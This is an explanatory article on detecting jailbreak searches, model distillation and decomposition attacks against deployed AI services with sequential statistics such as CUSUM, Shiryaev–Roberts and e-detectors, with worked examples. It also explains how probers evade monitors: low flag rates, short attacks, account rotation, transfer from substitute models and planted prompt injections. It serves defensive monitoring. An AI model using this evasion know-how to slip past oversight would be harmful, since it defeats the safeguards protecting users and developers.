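# Detecting Adversarial Probing of Deployed AI Models with Sequential Change Detection

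## What is a probing campaign, and why watch the whole stream of queries?

A probing campaign is a series of queries that someone sends to a deployed AI model to find, step by step, an input that defeats its safeguards, to copy the model, or to piece together a forbidden result. Sequential change detection is a branch of statistics for data that arrive one item at a time. It studies how soon an observer can tell that the process behind the data has changed, and how often they will raise a false alarm. Factory inspectors were among its first users. Companies that run AI models as a service hope to use the same mathematics to detect a campaign among incoming queries in time to stop it.

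A deployed model is one that people outside the developer's organisation can use. It usually runs on the developer's servers, so users send text or images and get answers back without ever holding the model itself. An attacker with only this kind of access is called a black-box attacker. They can't use the model's internal parameters to calculate which change to an input would do the most damage, so they have to try changes and look at the results. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) studied a strict form of this called the hard-label setting, where the service returns only a category ("dog", "spam") and no confidence score. They considered it the most realistic form, and pointed to commercial image-recognition services and e-mail spam filters that work this way.

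Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and some also put a safety classifier around the model. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes classifiers that monitor the inputs and outputs of the company's Claude models and block potentially harmful content. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, so about one attempt in 23 still succeeded.

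### What one verdict gives away

Each query tells an attacker at most one bit of information if the only answer is "allowed" or "blocked". That can be enough for an adaptive attacker, who uses earlier answers to choose the next query. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, work from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues defeated the strongest classifiers in commercial use with only this information. Their attack also triggered many flags, so they recommend monitoring across batches of traffic as well as judging single interactions.

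A company could try to hide its classifiers' verdicts from users, but honest customers dislike that. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, a user who trips the classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5 sees the service switch to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic had planned to intervene silently in a narrow set of cases, but dropped the plan within 48 hours of a public outcry.

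Many services show far more than a verdict, which helps attackers succeed in fewer queries. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured the leak as the mutual information between what the attacker sees and whether the attack works. The leak is zero bits if the answer is no guide to success, and one bit if it settles a fifty-fifty question. They attacked seven models, now old, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. An attacker who saw only the text of the answers needed about a thousand queries. Adding the model's word-by-word probabilities reduced that to about a hundred, and displaying its full reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. For attackers who revised their prompts, the number of queries was almost inversely proportional to the leak, so doubling the leak roughly halved the queries. Kaneko and Baldwin also state a theorem that the minimum number of queries is log(1/ε)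 divided by the leak, where ε is the failure rate the attacker will tolerate. This can't be true in general, because an answer that gave the secret away outright would end the search after one query whatever ε was, so the measurements are better evidence than the theorem. They also show that attackers who only paraphrased a fixed prompt needed many more queries and hardly benefited from a larger leak.

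### What campaigns are after

Campaigns differ in what counts as success, and with it in how late an alarm can come and still be of use.

Much of the research concerns the search for a single input that defeats the model. For an image classifier, that input is an adversarial example, such as a picture of a dog altered so slightly that a person would still call it a dog but the classifier calls it something else. A black-box attacker starts from an altered picture, queries many slight variations of it to find a promising direction, changes the picture slightly in that direction and repeats. For a language model, the input is a jailbreak, and the search looks broadly similar. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the research institute AI4I put 7,826 harmful requests to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks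 came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. Fixed templates such as ciphers and role-play framings succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, over about 50,000 attempts on each model.

Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that testers at the AI Security Institute had jailbroken every frontier model they tried, though for some models the time such a search took had grown from ten minutes to seven hours within half a year. An attacker needs only one working prompt, which they can reuse until somebody fixes the vulnerability, so an alarm raised after they find it can only limit the damage.

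Copying a model has no such moment, because each answer adds only a little. The attacker sends many queries, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Researchers call this extraction, or distillation when a weaker model learns from a stronger one's outputs (developers also legitimately distil their own models to make cheaper versions). Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of gathering over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One sample prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and reason from real data. Nobody would block that prompt on its own, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest extraction. Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign, the largest at over 13 million exchanges, before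 MiniMax had released the model it was training, so an alarm may still be useful even if it comes millions of queries late. This is Anthropic's own account of its rivals, but the difference between a single prompt and the pattern doesn't depend on who sent the queries.

The hardest campaigns to detect use decomposition attacks, which collect a forbidden result in harmless-looking pieces. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) wrote multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong. GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, because it nearly always refused. The best conventional jailbreak raised that to 18.7%. They then used a small model that had no safeguards and scored close to chance on these questions by itself. It split each question into innocuous sub-questions, sent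 those to GPT-5 and combined the replies. This produced the right answer 45% to 51% of the time, depending on how well the small model split the questions.

Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, did poorly when it read the sub-questions one by one. Its AUC was 0.60, meaning it would rank a harmful sub-question above a harmless one 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Training the classifier on the same attack raised its AUC to 0.76.

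This also happens outside the laboratory. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Attackers used the coding tool Claude Code to target thirty victims, and split the operation into "small, seemingly innocent" jobs such as mapping a system or checking credentials. Anthropic worked out what they were doing by combining evidence from separate sessions.

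### Unlimited retries

A stateless monitor judges each query or conversation without considering earlier ones, so a blocked attacker can try again, having lost only the time and price of a query. Most language-model services work this way, according to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that a thousand attempts all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. After 3,000 attempts, it is about 95%. If the safeguards were ten times better and let through one attempt in 10,000, the attacker could reach the same odds by sending ten times as many queries.

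The chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success on each try. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested this formula on jailbreaking data for 159 harmful prompts. It fit each prompt well but not the average over prompts, because *p* varied enormously and a few prompts took a very large number of tries to break. In a hypothetical case where half of all targets fall with probability 0.2% per try and the other half never do, the average probability is 0.1%, but a thousand tries break 43% of targets, compared with 63% if every target had the average probability.

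Test results from a recent model show the same unevenness. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while working. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of all attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13. In a companion test on operating a computer's graphical interface, the success rate per attempt was nearly identical, and every success came from just one of 14 scenarios. A low success rate per attempt can therefore hide a few scenarios that are easy to attack, and an attacker who can keep retrying will find them.

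Learning from earlier attempts raises an attacker's odds. Sun and colleagues built a set of 91 tasks that models refuse when asked outright, and sent the pieces of each task through a range of defences. An attacker with a fixed approach completed 47.2% of the tasks. One that saw only whether each request passed, and shifted its later requests toward whatever had worked, completed 99.4%. The 63% figure is what blind repetition would achieve against one target of known weakness. Serious attackers do not repeat themselves blindly, and their odds can be higher or lower than that.

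Anthropic says in the same system card that real-world attackers rarely get hundreds of attempts, because repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, but this is true only if someone is counting the attempts.

### Watching the stream

A stateful monitor uses earlier queries as well as the current one. It watches a query stream, which is the series of queries from one conversation, one account or the whole service, in order of arrival. Earlier queries are useful because an attacker who learns from the model's answers sends queries that resemble one another, like the image attacker's near-copies. Chen and colleagues built their 2019 detector on that resemblance. One query that is slightly more typical of attackers than of ordinary users is very weak evidence of an attack, but two hundred in a row are hard to explain as ordinary use. CUSUM, the classic sequential detector, accumulates this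 evidence in a running score that rises with each suspicious query and triggers an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

The change point is when normal use turns into probing, and the defender doesn't know when or whether it will happen. It is the first query in an account opened for the attack, but may come after months of honest use in a stolen account. The detection delay is the number of queries between the change point and the alarm, and it determines how much the attacker can learn before being detected. A false alarm is one raised on normal traffic. Lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, and no threshold eliminates both.

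Researchers measure these quantities in different units, which makes their results hard to compare. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues measure delay as the number of attacker turns before the monitor flags a harmful one, and false positives as the share of benign conversations in which the monitor refuses anything. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) credits an alarm only if it falls within a "harm window", so a monitor gets no credit for flagging everyone at the first message or for flagging an attack after the window has closed.

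For some campaigns that window is small. Most of the jailbreaks that AI4I confirmed came within the first one or two rewrites of the prompt, which leaves very little evidence for a detector to accumulate. Distillation involves millions of exchanges, so it gives a detector far more to work with.

### Attacks that leave no queries to watch

Some attackers do their probing on a model other than the target. In what Chen and colleagues call a zero-query attack, the attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, finds an adversarial example that fools it, and sends that example to the target. The example works there surprisingly often, though not always. Language models are also vulnerable to this kind of transfer. The automated attacker in Anthropic's coding tests had refined its methods on earlier models before it was used against Opus 5. When such an attack works on the first attempt,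 the target's operator sees only one query, so there is no campaign to detect.

Models with openly published weights make this easier, because anyone can run them on their own hardware, where the developer can't see the queries. Davies estimated that they are also about 15 times easier to break than closed systems.

Prompt injection can also escape, because the queries that reach the developer come from the victim. The attacker plants instructions in a web page or an e-mail, waits for somebody's AI agent to read them, and may never open an account with the service. A monitor may still catch the malicious text when the agent reads it, but it can't learn from a stream of the attacker's failed attempts. Chen and colleagues accepted from the start that watching queries could not stop zero-query attacks, and proposed pairing their detector with a classifier trained to resist adversarial examples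 made on other models.

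## How does a sequential detector decide when to raise the alarm?

The designer of a detector that keeps a running score must decide in advance how much each query adds or subtracts and what total triggers the alarm. Statisticians developed methods for making both choices between the 1940s and the 1980s.

Suppose a company runs a safety classifier on each account's queries. The classifier flags 1% of a normal user's queries by mistake and 20% of a prober's. Blocking the flagged queries does not stop the prober, because four out of five of the prober's queries still get through. Closing an account at its first flag would stop most probers within a few queries, but a normal user would lose their account after about a hundred queries on average.

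*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) begins its history of the subject with Walter Shewhart's control chart, on which a factory inspector plots each measurement and raises an alarm when one falls outside fixed limits. The rule is simple and still common, but like a stateless monitor, it ignores earlier measurements, so it can be very slow to detect a small fault.

### The weight of one query

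A prober's query is 20 times as likely to be flagged as a normal user's (20% against 1%). The natural logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so each flag adds 3.00 to the score. A prober's query is slightly less likely to go unflagged (80% against 99%), and the natural logarithm of 0.80/0.99 is −0.21, so each unflagged query subtracts 0.21. The values 3.00 and −0.21 are the log-likelihood ratios for a flagged and an unflagged query. If the queries are independent, the likelihood ratio of a whole sequence is the product of the ratios for each query, so the detector can compute its logarithm by adding these values.

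One flag therefore counts for as much as 14 unflagged queries. A normal user's score still falls on average because they are rarely flagged. Their expected change per query is 0.01 × 3.00 − 0.99 × 0.21, or about −0.18. For a prober, it is 0.20 × 3.00 − 0.80 × 0.21, or +0.429 without the rounding. The prober's average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how well this classifier's flags distinguish the attack from normal use. A better classifier would raise D for the same attack.

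### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, published in 1945, was the first method to use these sums properly. The observer adds up log-likelihood ratios, starting with the first query, and stops when the sum reaches either of two thresholds. The observer decides that the user is a prober if the sum reaches the upper threshold, or a normal user if it reaches the lower one. While the sum is between the two, the observer waits for another query.

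The error rates the observer will tolerate determine the thresholds. Let α be the chance of accusing a normal user and β the chance of clearing a prober. *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos, 2026) gives the standard values, which are about ln((1 − β)/α) for the upper threshold and ln(β/(1 − α)) for the lower. If both error rates are 1%, the thresholds are +4.6 and −4.6. Two flags among an account's first eight queries would be enough to accuse it, and 22 unflagged queries in a row would clear it. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

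However, the test only checks whether an account has belonged to a prober from the start, and it ends after one verdict. Someone who steals an account that has already passed can probe freely. Removing the lower threshold and continuing to add to the sum doesn't help. After 1,000 normal queries, the sum would be around −181, and a prober who took over the account could send about 420 queries before the sum even got back to zero.

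### Page's CUSUM

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, solved this in 1954 by putting a floor under the sum. Write S for the score and ℓ for the log-likelihood ratio of the newest query. The rule is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ℓ_t), starting from S_0 = 0,

with an alarm as soon as S_t reaches a threshold h. However long an account has behaved well, its score is never below zero, so good behaviour earns no credit that an attacker could spend later.

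Because the score cannot fall below zero, it equals the largest sum that any unbroken run of queries ending at the current one would give, or zero if all those sums are negative. CUSUM therefore considers every possible change point at once and scores the account by the one that gives the strongest evidence of probing, while storing only one number. It is also a series of Wald tests with the lower threshold at zero, where a new test starts with the next query whenever the previous test clears the account.

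Here is a run worked by hand, with h = 13.8. The account's score is zero when the probing begins.

| Query since probing began | Classifier's verdict | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | no flags | none (floor) | 0 |
| 4 | flag | +3.00 | 3.00 |
| 5–8 | no flags | −0.84 | 2.16 |
| 9 | flag | +3.00 | 5.16 |
| 10 | no flag | −0.21 | 4.95 |
| 11 | flag | +3.00 | 7.95 |
| 12–16 | no flags | −1.05 | 6.90 |
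| 17 | flag | +3.00 | 9.90 |
| 18–23 | no flags | −1.26 | 8.64 |
| 24 | flag | +3.00 | 11.64 |
| 25 | no flag | −0.21 | 11.43 |
| 26 | flag | +3.00 | 14.43: alarm |

The classifier missed 20 of the 26 queries, and no single flag was remarkable. A normal user also gets flagged, but usually only about once every hundred queries, and 15 unflagged queries bring the score from 3.00 back to zero.

### The delay law

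The threshold h = 13.8 is the natural logarithm of a million, and it keeps false alarms at least a million normal queries apart on average. For a normal user, the likelihood ratio of a single query is 20 with probability 0.01 and 0.808 with probability 0.99, which averages 1. Products of such ratios also average 1. A positive quantity that averages 1 exceeds e^h with probability at most e^−h, and the same limit holds for the chance that a running product ever gets that high. Each Wald test in the chain therefore ends in a false alarm with probability at most e^−h, so a false alarm takes at least e^h tests on average. Every test uses at least one query, so the mean time between false alarms, γ, is also at least e^h. A defender who wants a given γ can set h = ln γ.

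During an attack, the score climbs by D per query on average, so it needs about h/D queries to reach the threshold. Putting the two together gives

detection delay ≈ ln γ / D.

With γ = 1,000,000 and D = 0.429, that is 13.8/0.429, or about 32 queries.

The threshold depends on the logarithm of γ, so making false alarms ten times rarer raises the threshold by 2.3 and the delay by only about five queries. D divides the whole expression, so halving the attack's visibility doubles the delay. A defender therefore gains much more from a classifier that better separates probers from users than from fine-tuning the threshold, and an attacker gains just as much from lowering D.

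False alarms arrive almost at random, so even when the mean time to a false alarm is a million queries, a normal user has about a 1% chance of setting one off in any 10,000 queries, and a service with many accounts will see them regularly. The detection delay also varies, with a standard deviation of about 16 queries in this example, so an unlucky defender may wait for 40 or more.

### In what sense CUSUM is the best rule

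Page had no proof that his rule was a good one. To prove anything, statisticians first had to define a short delay when the change point was unknown. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, chose a worst-case definition. Let ν be the number of normal queries before the attack and T the query at which the alarm comes. Lorden takes the average of T − ν separately for each ν and each possible history of those ν queries, counting T − ν as zero when the alarm comes before the attack. His criterion is the largest of these averages, and the best detector minimizes it while keeping the mean time between false alarms at γ or more.

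For CUSUM, the worst history is one that leaves the score at zero, where a new account also starts. If accidental flags had already raised the score, the alarm would come sooner. The criterion is therefore easy to compute, because a simulation only has to start the attack at the first query.

Lorden proved that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the smallest possible worst-case delay tends to one as γ grows. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, calls this the first optimality result for the problem. The proof uses one-sided Wald tests to show that CUSUM with threshold ln γ achieves a delay of about ln γ / D and that no other rule can do better to first order. According to *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022), George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every γ of 1 or more, so γ need not be large.

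Moustakides's theorem is a strong result, but it requires strong assumptions. The queries must be independent, and the defender must know the distribution of scores both under normal use and under attack. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) adds that the classical results apply to the true log-likelihood ratio, not to detectors that use an approximation. If an AI company feeds a classifier's raw score into the CUSUM formula, the resulting monitor may be useful, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

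### A prober who is harder to see

Now suppose the prober writes more carefully, so the classifier flags only 2% of their queries. Their queries are still twice as likely to be flagged as a normal user's, so each flag adds 0.69 and each unflagged query subtracts 0.010. D falls to 0.0039, less than a hundredth of its former value, and the first-order delay rises to about 3,500 queries.

Both first-order figures are too high. Finer formulas, due to Rasul Khan, appear in Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. With D₀ for the average amount that a normal query takes off the score before the floor applies, they are

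γ ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / D₀ and delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h) / D.

D₀ is 0.181 when the prober's flag rate is 20% and 0.0031 when it is 2%. Solving the left-hand formula for h and substituting the result into the right-hand one gives the last two rows of this table.

| γ = 1,000,000 | Prober's flag rate 20% | Prober's flag rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Score for a flag | +3.00 | +0.69 |
| Score for no flag | −0.21 | −0.010 |
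| D | 0.429 | 0.0039 |
| First-order delay | 32 queries | 3,500 queries |
| Threshold, finer formula | 12.1 | 8.05 |
| Delay, finer formula | 26 queries | 1,800 queries |

Most of the reduction in delay comes from lowering the threshold. The threshold h = ln γ is safe but higher than necessary, especially when each query provides little information. With h at 13.8, the mean time between false alarms would be about 5.5 million queries for the detector built for a 20% flag rate, and about 320 million for the one built for 2%. The defender asked for only one million, so they can lower the threshold until the mean time falls to that. For the careful prober, this alone cuts the delay from about 3,500 queries to 2,050.

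The floor at zero accounts for the other 250. Early in an attack, unflagged queries would often push the score below zero, but the floor stops it there, so the prober loses some of their benefit. This shortens the delay by about 1/D queries, which is the −1 in the delay formula.

Khan's formulas leave out the overshoot, the amount by which the score jumps past the threshold. In the run worked above, the last flag took the score from 11.43 to 14.43. Ramtin and colleagues prove that the formulas become exact as the attack's distribution approaches the normal one, provided the overshoot shrinks to zero. The formulas therefore suit the careful prober better than the careless one. For the careless prober, the errors happen to cancel, because allowing for overshoot lets the threshold drop further, to about 11, but the delay is still 26 or 27 queries.

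A sequential detector can find small changes by adding up evidence over many observations. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulate a noisy signal whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations. The rise is invisible in a plot of the data, but a sequential detector finds it about 500 observations later. Whether a delay of 500 observations, or 1,800 queries, is short enough depends on how many the attacker needs.

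### Bayesian and Shiryaev–Roberts detectors

Unlike CUSUM, the Bayesian version that Albert Shiryaev developed in the early 1960s makes an assumption about when an attack is likely to begin. The defender chooses a probability ρ that any given query is the first of a campaign, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that a campaign has already started. The detector raises the alarm when that probability passes a limit. Shiryaev proved that, for independent observations and a constant ρ, this rule gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

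The output is a probability, which is easier to explain to a reviewer than a CUSUM score. If ρ is one in 10,000 and monitoring begins with the run in the table, the probability that a campaign is under way reaches 87% at the fourth flag and 97% at the fifth. Choosing ρ is difficult because a company can only guess how often accounts turn to probing, and the guess may soon be out of date.

The Shiryaev–Roberts detector is what remains when ρ shrinks to zero. It keeps a number R, which it updates with each new likelihood ratio L (20 for a flag and 0.808 otherwise):

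R_t = (1 + R_(t−1)) × L_t.

R adds up the evidence for every possible starting point, whereas CUSUM keeps only the one with the strongest evidence. Raising the alarm when R ≥ γ guarantees the required mean time between false alarms. On the run in the table, R is about 290,000 after query 25 and 5.8 million after query 26, so the alarm comes at the same query as CUSUM's.

The choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts depends on which delays matter. In *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, Pollak replaced Lorden's worst history with an average over the histories that have not yet caused an alarm, and found that a Shiryaev–Roberts type rule is nearly optimal by that measure. Veeravalli and Banerjee add that the standard Shiryaev–Roberts rule is exactly optimal when the attack comes long after monitoring began. Its guarantee therefore fits a stolen older account, while CUSUM's fits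 a new account opened for the attack. To first order, both rules have the same delay, ln γ / D.

Lorden's worst-case criterion has another justification when there is an opponent. In *Sequential change detection revisited*, a 2008 paper that Veeravalli and Banerjee summarise, Moustakides lets the start of the change depend on what has happened so far. An adversary who sees the observations and picks the worst moment to begin causes the delay in Lorden's criterion, while one who can't see them causes the delay in Pollak's. A thief who can read a stolen account's history is closer to the adversary in Lorden's criterion.

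### When nobody knows what the attack looks like

All of this requires the defender to know the prober's flag rate, and a wrong guess can greatly delay the alarm. If the detector built for the 20% prober is used on the careful 2% prober, the average change per query is 0.02 × 3.00 − 0.98 × 0.21, or −0.15, so the score drifts down almost as it does for a normal user. An alarm will eventually come by chance, but only after tens of thousands of queries, compared with 1,800 for a detector built for the 2% prober. This detector's score drifts down for any attacker who keeps their flag rate below about 6.6%.

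The generalised likelihood ratio deals with this by estimating the attack from the data. For every possible starting point, the detector finds the flag rate that best fits the queries since then, and scores them as if that were the prober's true rate. Lorden proved that, for a standard family of distributions, a version of this method achieves the delay ln γ / D for each possible attack as γ grows, as though the defender had known the attack in advance. The method takes a lot of computation because there is no simple update from one query to the next. The detector has to keep the old queries and search them again each time, so in practice it looks back over a limited window. The threshold also has to allow for inflated scores, because the best-fitting rate always fits the data at least as well as the true one.

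A mixture avoids the search by averaging over a list of possible attacks. The defender gives each attack a weight, runs a detector for each, and takes the weighted average of their likelihood ratios (or their values of R). Suppose the list contains the careful 2% prober and the careless 20% prober with equal weight. The average is always at least half of either value, so at worst the right detector has to reach 2γ instead of γ. That requires an extra ln 2, or 0.69, of evidence, which takes under two more queries for the careless prober and about 180 for the careful one. With ten equally weighted attacks, the extra evidence is ln 10, which takes about five more queries for the careless prober and 590 for the careful one. These delays are small, and the defender doesn't have to guess which attack to expect, though an attack unlike anything on the list may still escape.

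Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos go further and use no examples of attacks. They train a model to predict or reconstruct normal data, then run a CUSUM on how far its errors stray from their usual size. They tested this on network-security data, among other things, and they prove that the threshold needed for a given γ grows with ln γ, as in the classical theory. Their method depends on attacks being harder to predict than normal traffic. It can't detect an attack that makes the model's errors smaller and steadier, as a campaign that sends thousands of variations on one template might well do.

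### E-detectors

The classical proofs also require the distribution of normal behaviour to be known exactly and never to change. In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) showed how to guarantee the false-alarm rate under much weaker assumptions. An e-detector is a nonnegative running quantity M whose average at the stopping point, when there is no attack, is at most the average number of queries up to that point, whatever rule decides when to stop. In symbols, E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ] for every stopping rule τ and every kind of behaviour the defender counts as normal.

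If the detector raises the alarm when M reaches γ, the average value of M at the alarm is at least γ. By the condition, the average number of queries up to the alarm is at least as large, which proves the guarantee. The proof doesn't need independent queries or a formula for the normal distribution. The Shiryaev–Roberts quantity R is an e-detector, and so is any weighted average of e-detectors, so mixtures have the guarantee too. Taking the largest of several e-detectors generally breaks the condition, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to the generalised likelihood ratio.

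Shin and colleagues treat yes-or-no data, such as flags, in which the normal rate only has to stay below a cap. Below the cap, the rate may vary and depend on what came before. With a cap of 1%, the same likelihood ratios as before still work. If a user's true rate on some day is 0.5%, the average ratio is 0.005 × 20 + 0.995 × 0.808, or 0.90, and anything up to 1 is safe. The paper's example is the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team whose performance varied too much for any simple model. The detector, set to give at most one false alarm per thousand games on average, raised its alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

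The guarantee on false alarms holds even if an adversary watches the stream and chooses when and how to attack. The guarantee on delay is weaker because it relies on Shin and colleagues' assumption that observations after the change are independent of the earlier ones and follow a stable pattern, which may not hold for an adaptive attacker. Shin and colleagues also describe a stricter option that limits the chance that an account ever has a false alarm. With this option, the delay grows with the logarithm of the account's age, so detection is slower for older accounts.

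### What query streams do to the assumptions

A cap on the normal flag rate still causes too many false alarms if it is set too low. Some honest users, such as toxicologists or security researchers, may have a normal flag rate of 2%, and a detector that uses only flags cannot distinguish them from the careful prober. The detector built for a 20% flag rate would raise a false alarm on them every few tens of thousands of queries, rather than every million as the defender had specified, and the one built for 2% would do so after about 1,800. Raising the cap to 2% protects these users, but it lengthens the first-order delay for the careless prober from 32 queries to 46 and makes the careful prober undetectable.

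The defender could instead learn each account's habits. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) extends e-detectors to the case where the distributions before and after the change are both unknown. Such a detector compares an account's past and present behaviour, so it may find a stolen account, but it would miss an account that has probed since its first query because there is no change to detect. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, reversed the usual problem by fixing the acceptable detection delay for a given attack and then making false alarms as rare as possible across the range of normal behaviour. That may suit a company that can describe the attack it fears more precisely than its customers' normal behaviour.

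The assumption that conversations most clearly violate is independence. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that each interaction depends on earlier ones because users adapt to previous answers, tools feed results back into later prompts, and developers update the model. For example, a normal user whose question is flagged by mistake might resend it four times out of annoyance, and the classifier would flag it each time. If the flags were independent, the chance of five in a row would be one in ten billion. But these flags all have the same cause, and together they add 15.00 to the score, enough to raise an alarm. An e-detector with a 1% cap doesn't help, because the cap must hold at every query given what came before, and right after a flag, this user's chance of another is close to 100%.

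The remedy is to score each query by how surprising it is given the earlier ones, so that a repeat of a flagged question adds little. Tze Leung Lai proved that an extended CUSUM of this kind still follows the delay law under fairly general conditions, with the long-run average of the conditional scores in place of D. This approach requires a model of how honest users behave after a refusal, which takes a lot of data to build. Xie suggests watching for changes in this conditional behaviour.

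Classical theory also assumes that a change lasts until the alarm. But a prober may stop after 15 queries because they have what they wanted, or return to normal use. A CUSUM score of 9 falls to zero after about 50 normal queries, leaving no record of the probing. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* argues that the usual criteria may be wrong for such changes, because the average delay they use includes alarms that come too late to matter. For a short attack, it makes more sense to maximise the chance of an alarm before the attack ends.

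## Can the alarm come in time without too many false ones?

A detector with an average delay of 32 queries will raise its alarm near the start of an attack that needs 10,000 queries, but often after the end of one that needs only 20. The defender therefore cares about the probability of an alarm within L queries, where L is the number of queries the attack needs.

Take the detector from the worked run, with its threshold of 13.8, and the prober whose queries the classifier flags 20% of the time. Four flags add only 12.0 to the score, so an alarm needs at least five and can't come before the fifth query. Counting the ways the flags can fall gives these probabilities:

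| Queries the attack needs (L) | Chance of an alarm in time |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3% |
| 20 | 21% |
| 50 | at least 81% |
| 100 | over 99% |

The alarm is certain to catch the 10,000-query attack but misses about four in five of the 20-query attacks. The defender could catch 92% of the short attacks by raising the alarm whenever two flags fall within 16 consecutive queries, but a normal user would then cause a false alarm about once every 800 queries.

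### Detection before a deadline

Transient change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with detection deadlines. *Sequential Detection of Transient Changes* (Nikiforov, Fillatre and Guépié, 2012) studies drinking water monitoring, where an alarm is useless after the contamination has passed, so it counts a late detection as a miss. Its criterion is to minimise the worst-case probability of a miss while capping the rate of false alarms over a given period. *Detecting a Suddenly Arriving Dynamic Profile* (Guépié, Fillatre and Nikiforov, 2017) optimises a family of CUSUM-like tests for this criterion and arrives at a moving average, which adds up the evidence from only a fixed number of the most recent observations.

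For yes-or-no flags, a moving average is a count of recent flags. Suppose the defender raises the alarm when the classifier has flagged at least five of an account's last 20 queries. This rule catches 37% of the 20-query attacks, and a normal user sets it off about once every three million queries. A CUSUM tuned to equally rare false alarms catches about the same share. The count is easier to explain, and the defender doesn't have to guess the prober's flag rate exactly.

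CUSUM needs only a small change to become optimal for deadlines, as Tartakovsky, Berenkov and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points*. They assumed that the attack has a constant chance ρ of ending at each observation. The best rule then subtracts a further −ln(1 − ρ) from the score each time, which is 0.05 per query if attacks last 20 queries on average. This discounts older evidence, because the attack it came from may already be over. If each further observation of delay multiplies the harm, the detector instead adds a constant to the score every time, according to a result by H. Vincent Poor that Halme and Koivunen (2026) describe in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*.

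Tartakovsky and colleagues simulated noisy data whose average jumps by two standard deviations, and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in any 20 observations. Their rule detected 37% of jumps that lasted five observations on average, 61% of those that lasted ten and 78% of those that lasted 20. For jumps of 1.2 standard deviations, the figures fell to 15%, 35% and 56%. The moving average did somewhat worse in these tests but better when every jump had the same known length. Ordinary CUSUM performed almost as well as the optimal rule.

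That reassuring result doesn't extend to very short attacks. In *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, Tajer and Heydari (2026) gave the detector only two observations to react, with false alarms 100 observations apart on average. In their simulation of a one-standard-deviation jump, CUSUM succeeded about 10% of the time and Shiryaev–Roberts 2%. A Shewhart chart, which looks at one observation at a time, succeeded 18% of the time, and the best possible rule for their average measure of success 19%. They also show that the Shewhart chart is exactly optimal if the alarm has to come on the first observation of the attack. Many of the jailbreaks AI4I confirmed came within one or two rewrites of the prompt. Against those, a company gains more from a better stateless classifier than from any way of adding up its verdicts.

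The first-order delay, ln γ / D, separates short attacks from long ones. Tajer and Heydari prove that if the deadline exceeds this delay by any fixed factor, the chance of an alarm in time approaches 1 as γ grows. In their simulations with shorter deadlines, the chance falls towards zero as γ grows. When γ is a million, the first-order delay is 32 queries. The 20-query attack is shorter than that, so raising γ to make false alarms rarer lowers the chance of catching it in time.

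### The price of an account

The 10,000-query attack is easy to detect, but closing the account at each alarm doesn't stop an attacker who can open another. The score resets to zero with each new account, while the attacker keeps everything they have learned. At 32 queries per account, the attack takes about 310 accounts, so whether it goes ahead may depend on how much an account costs.

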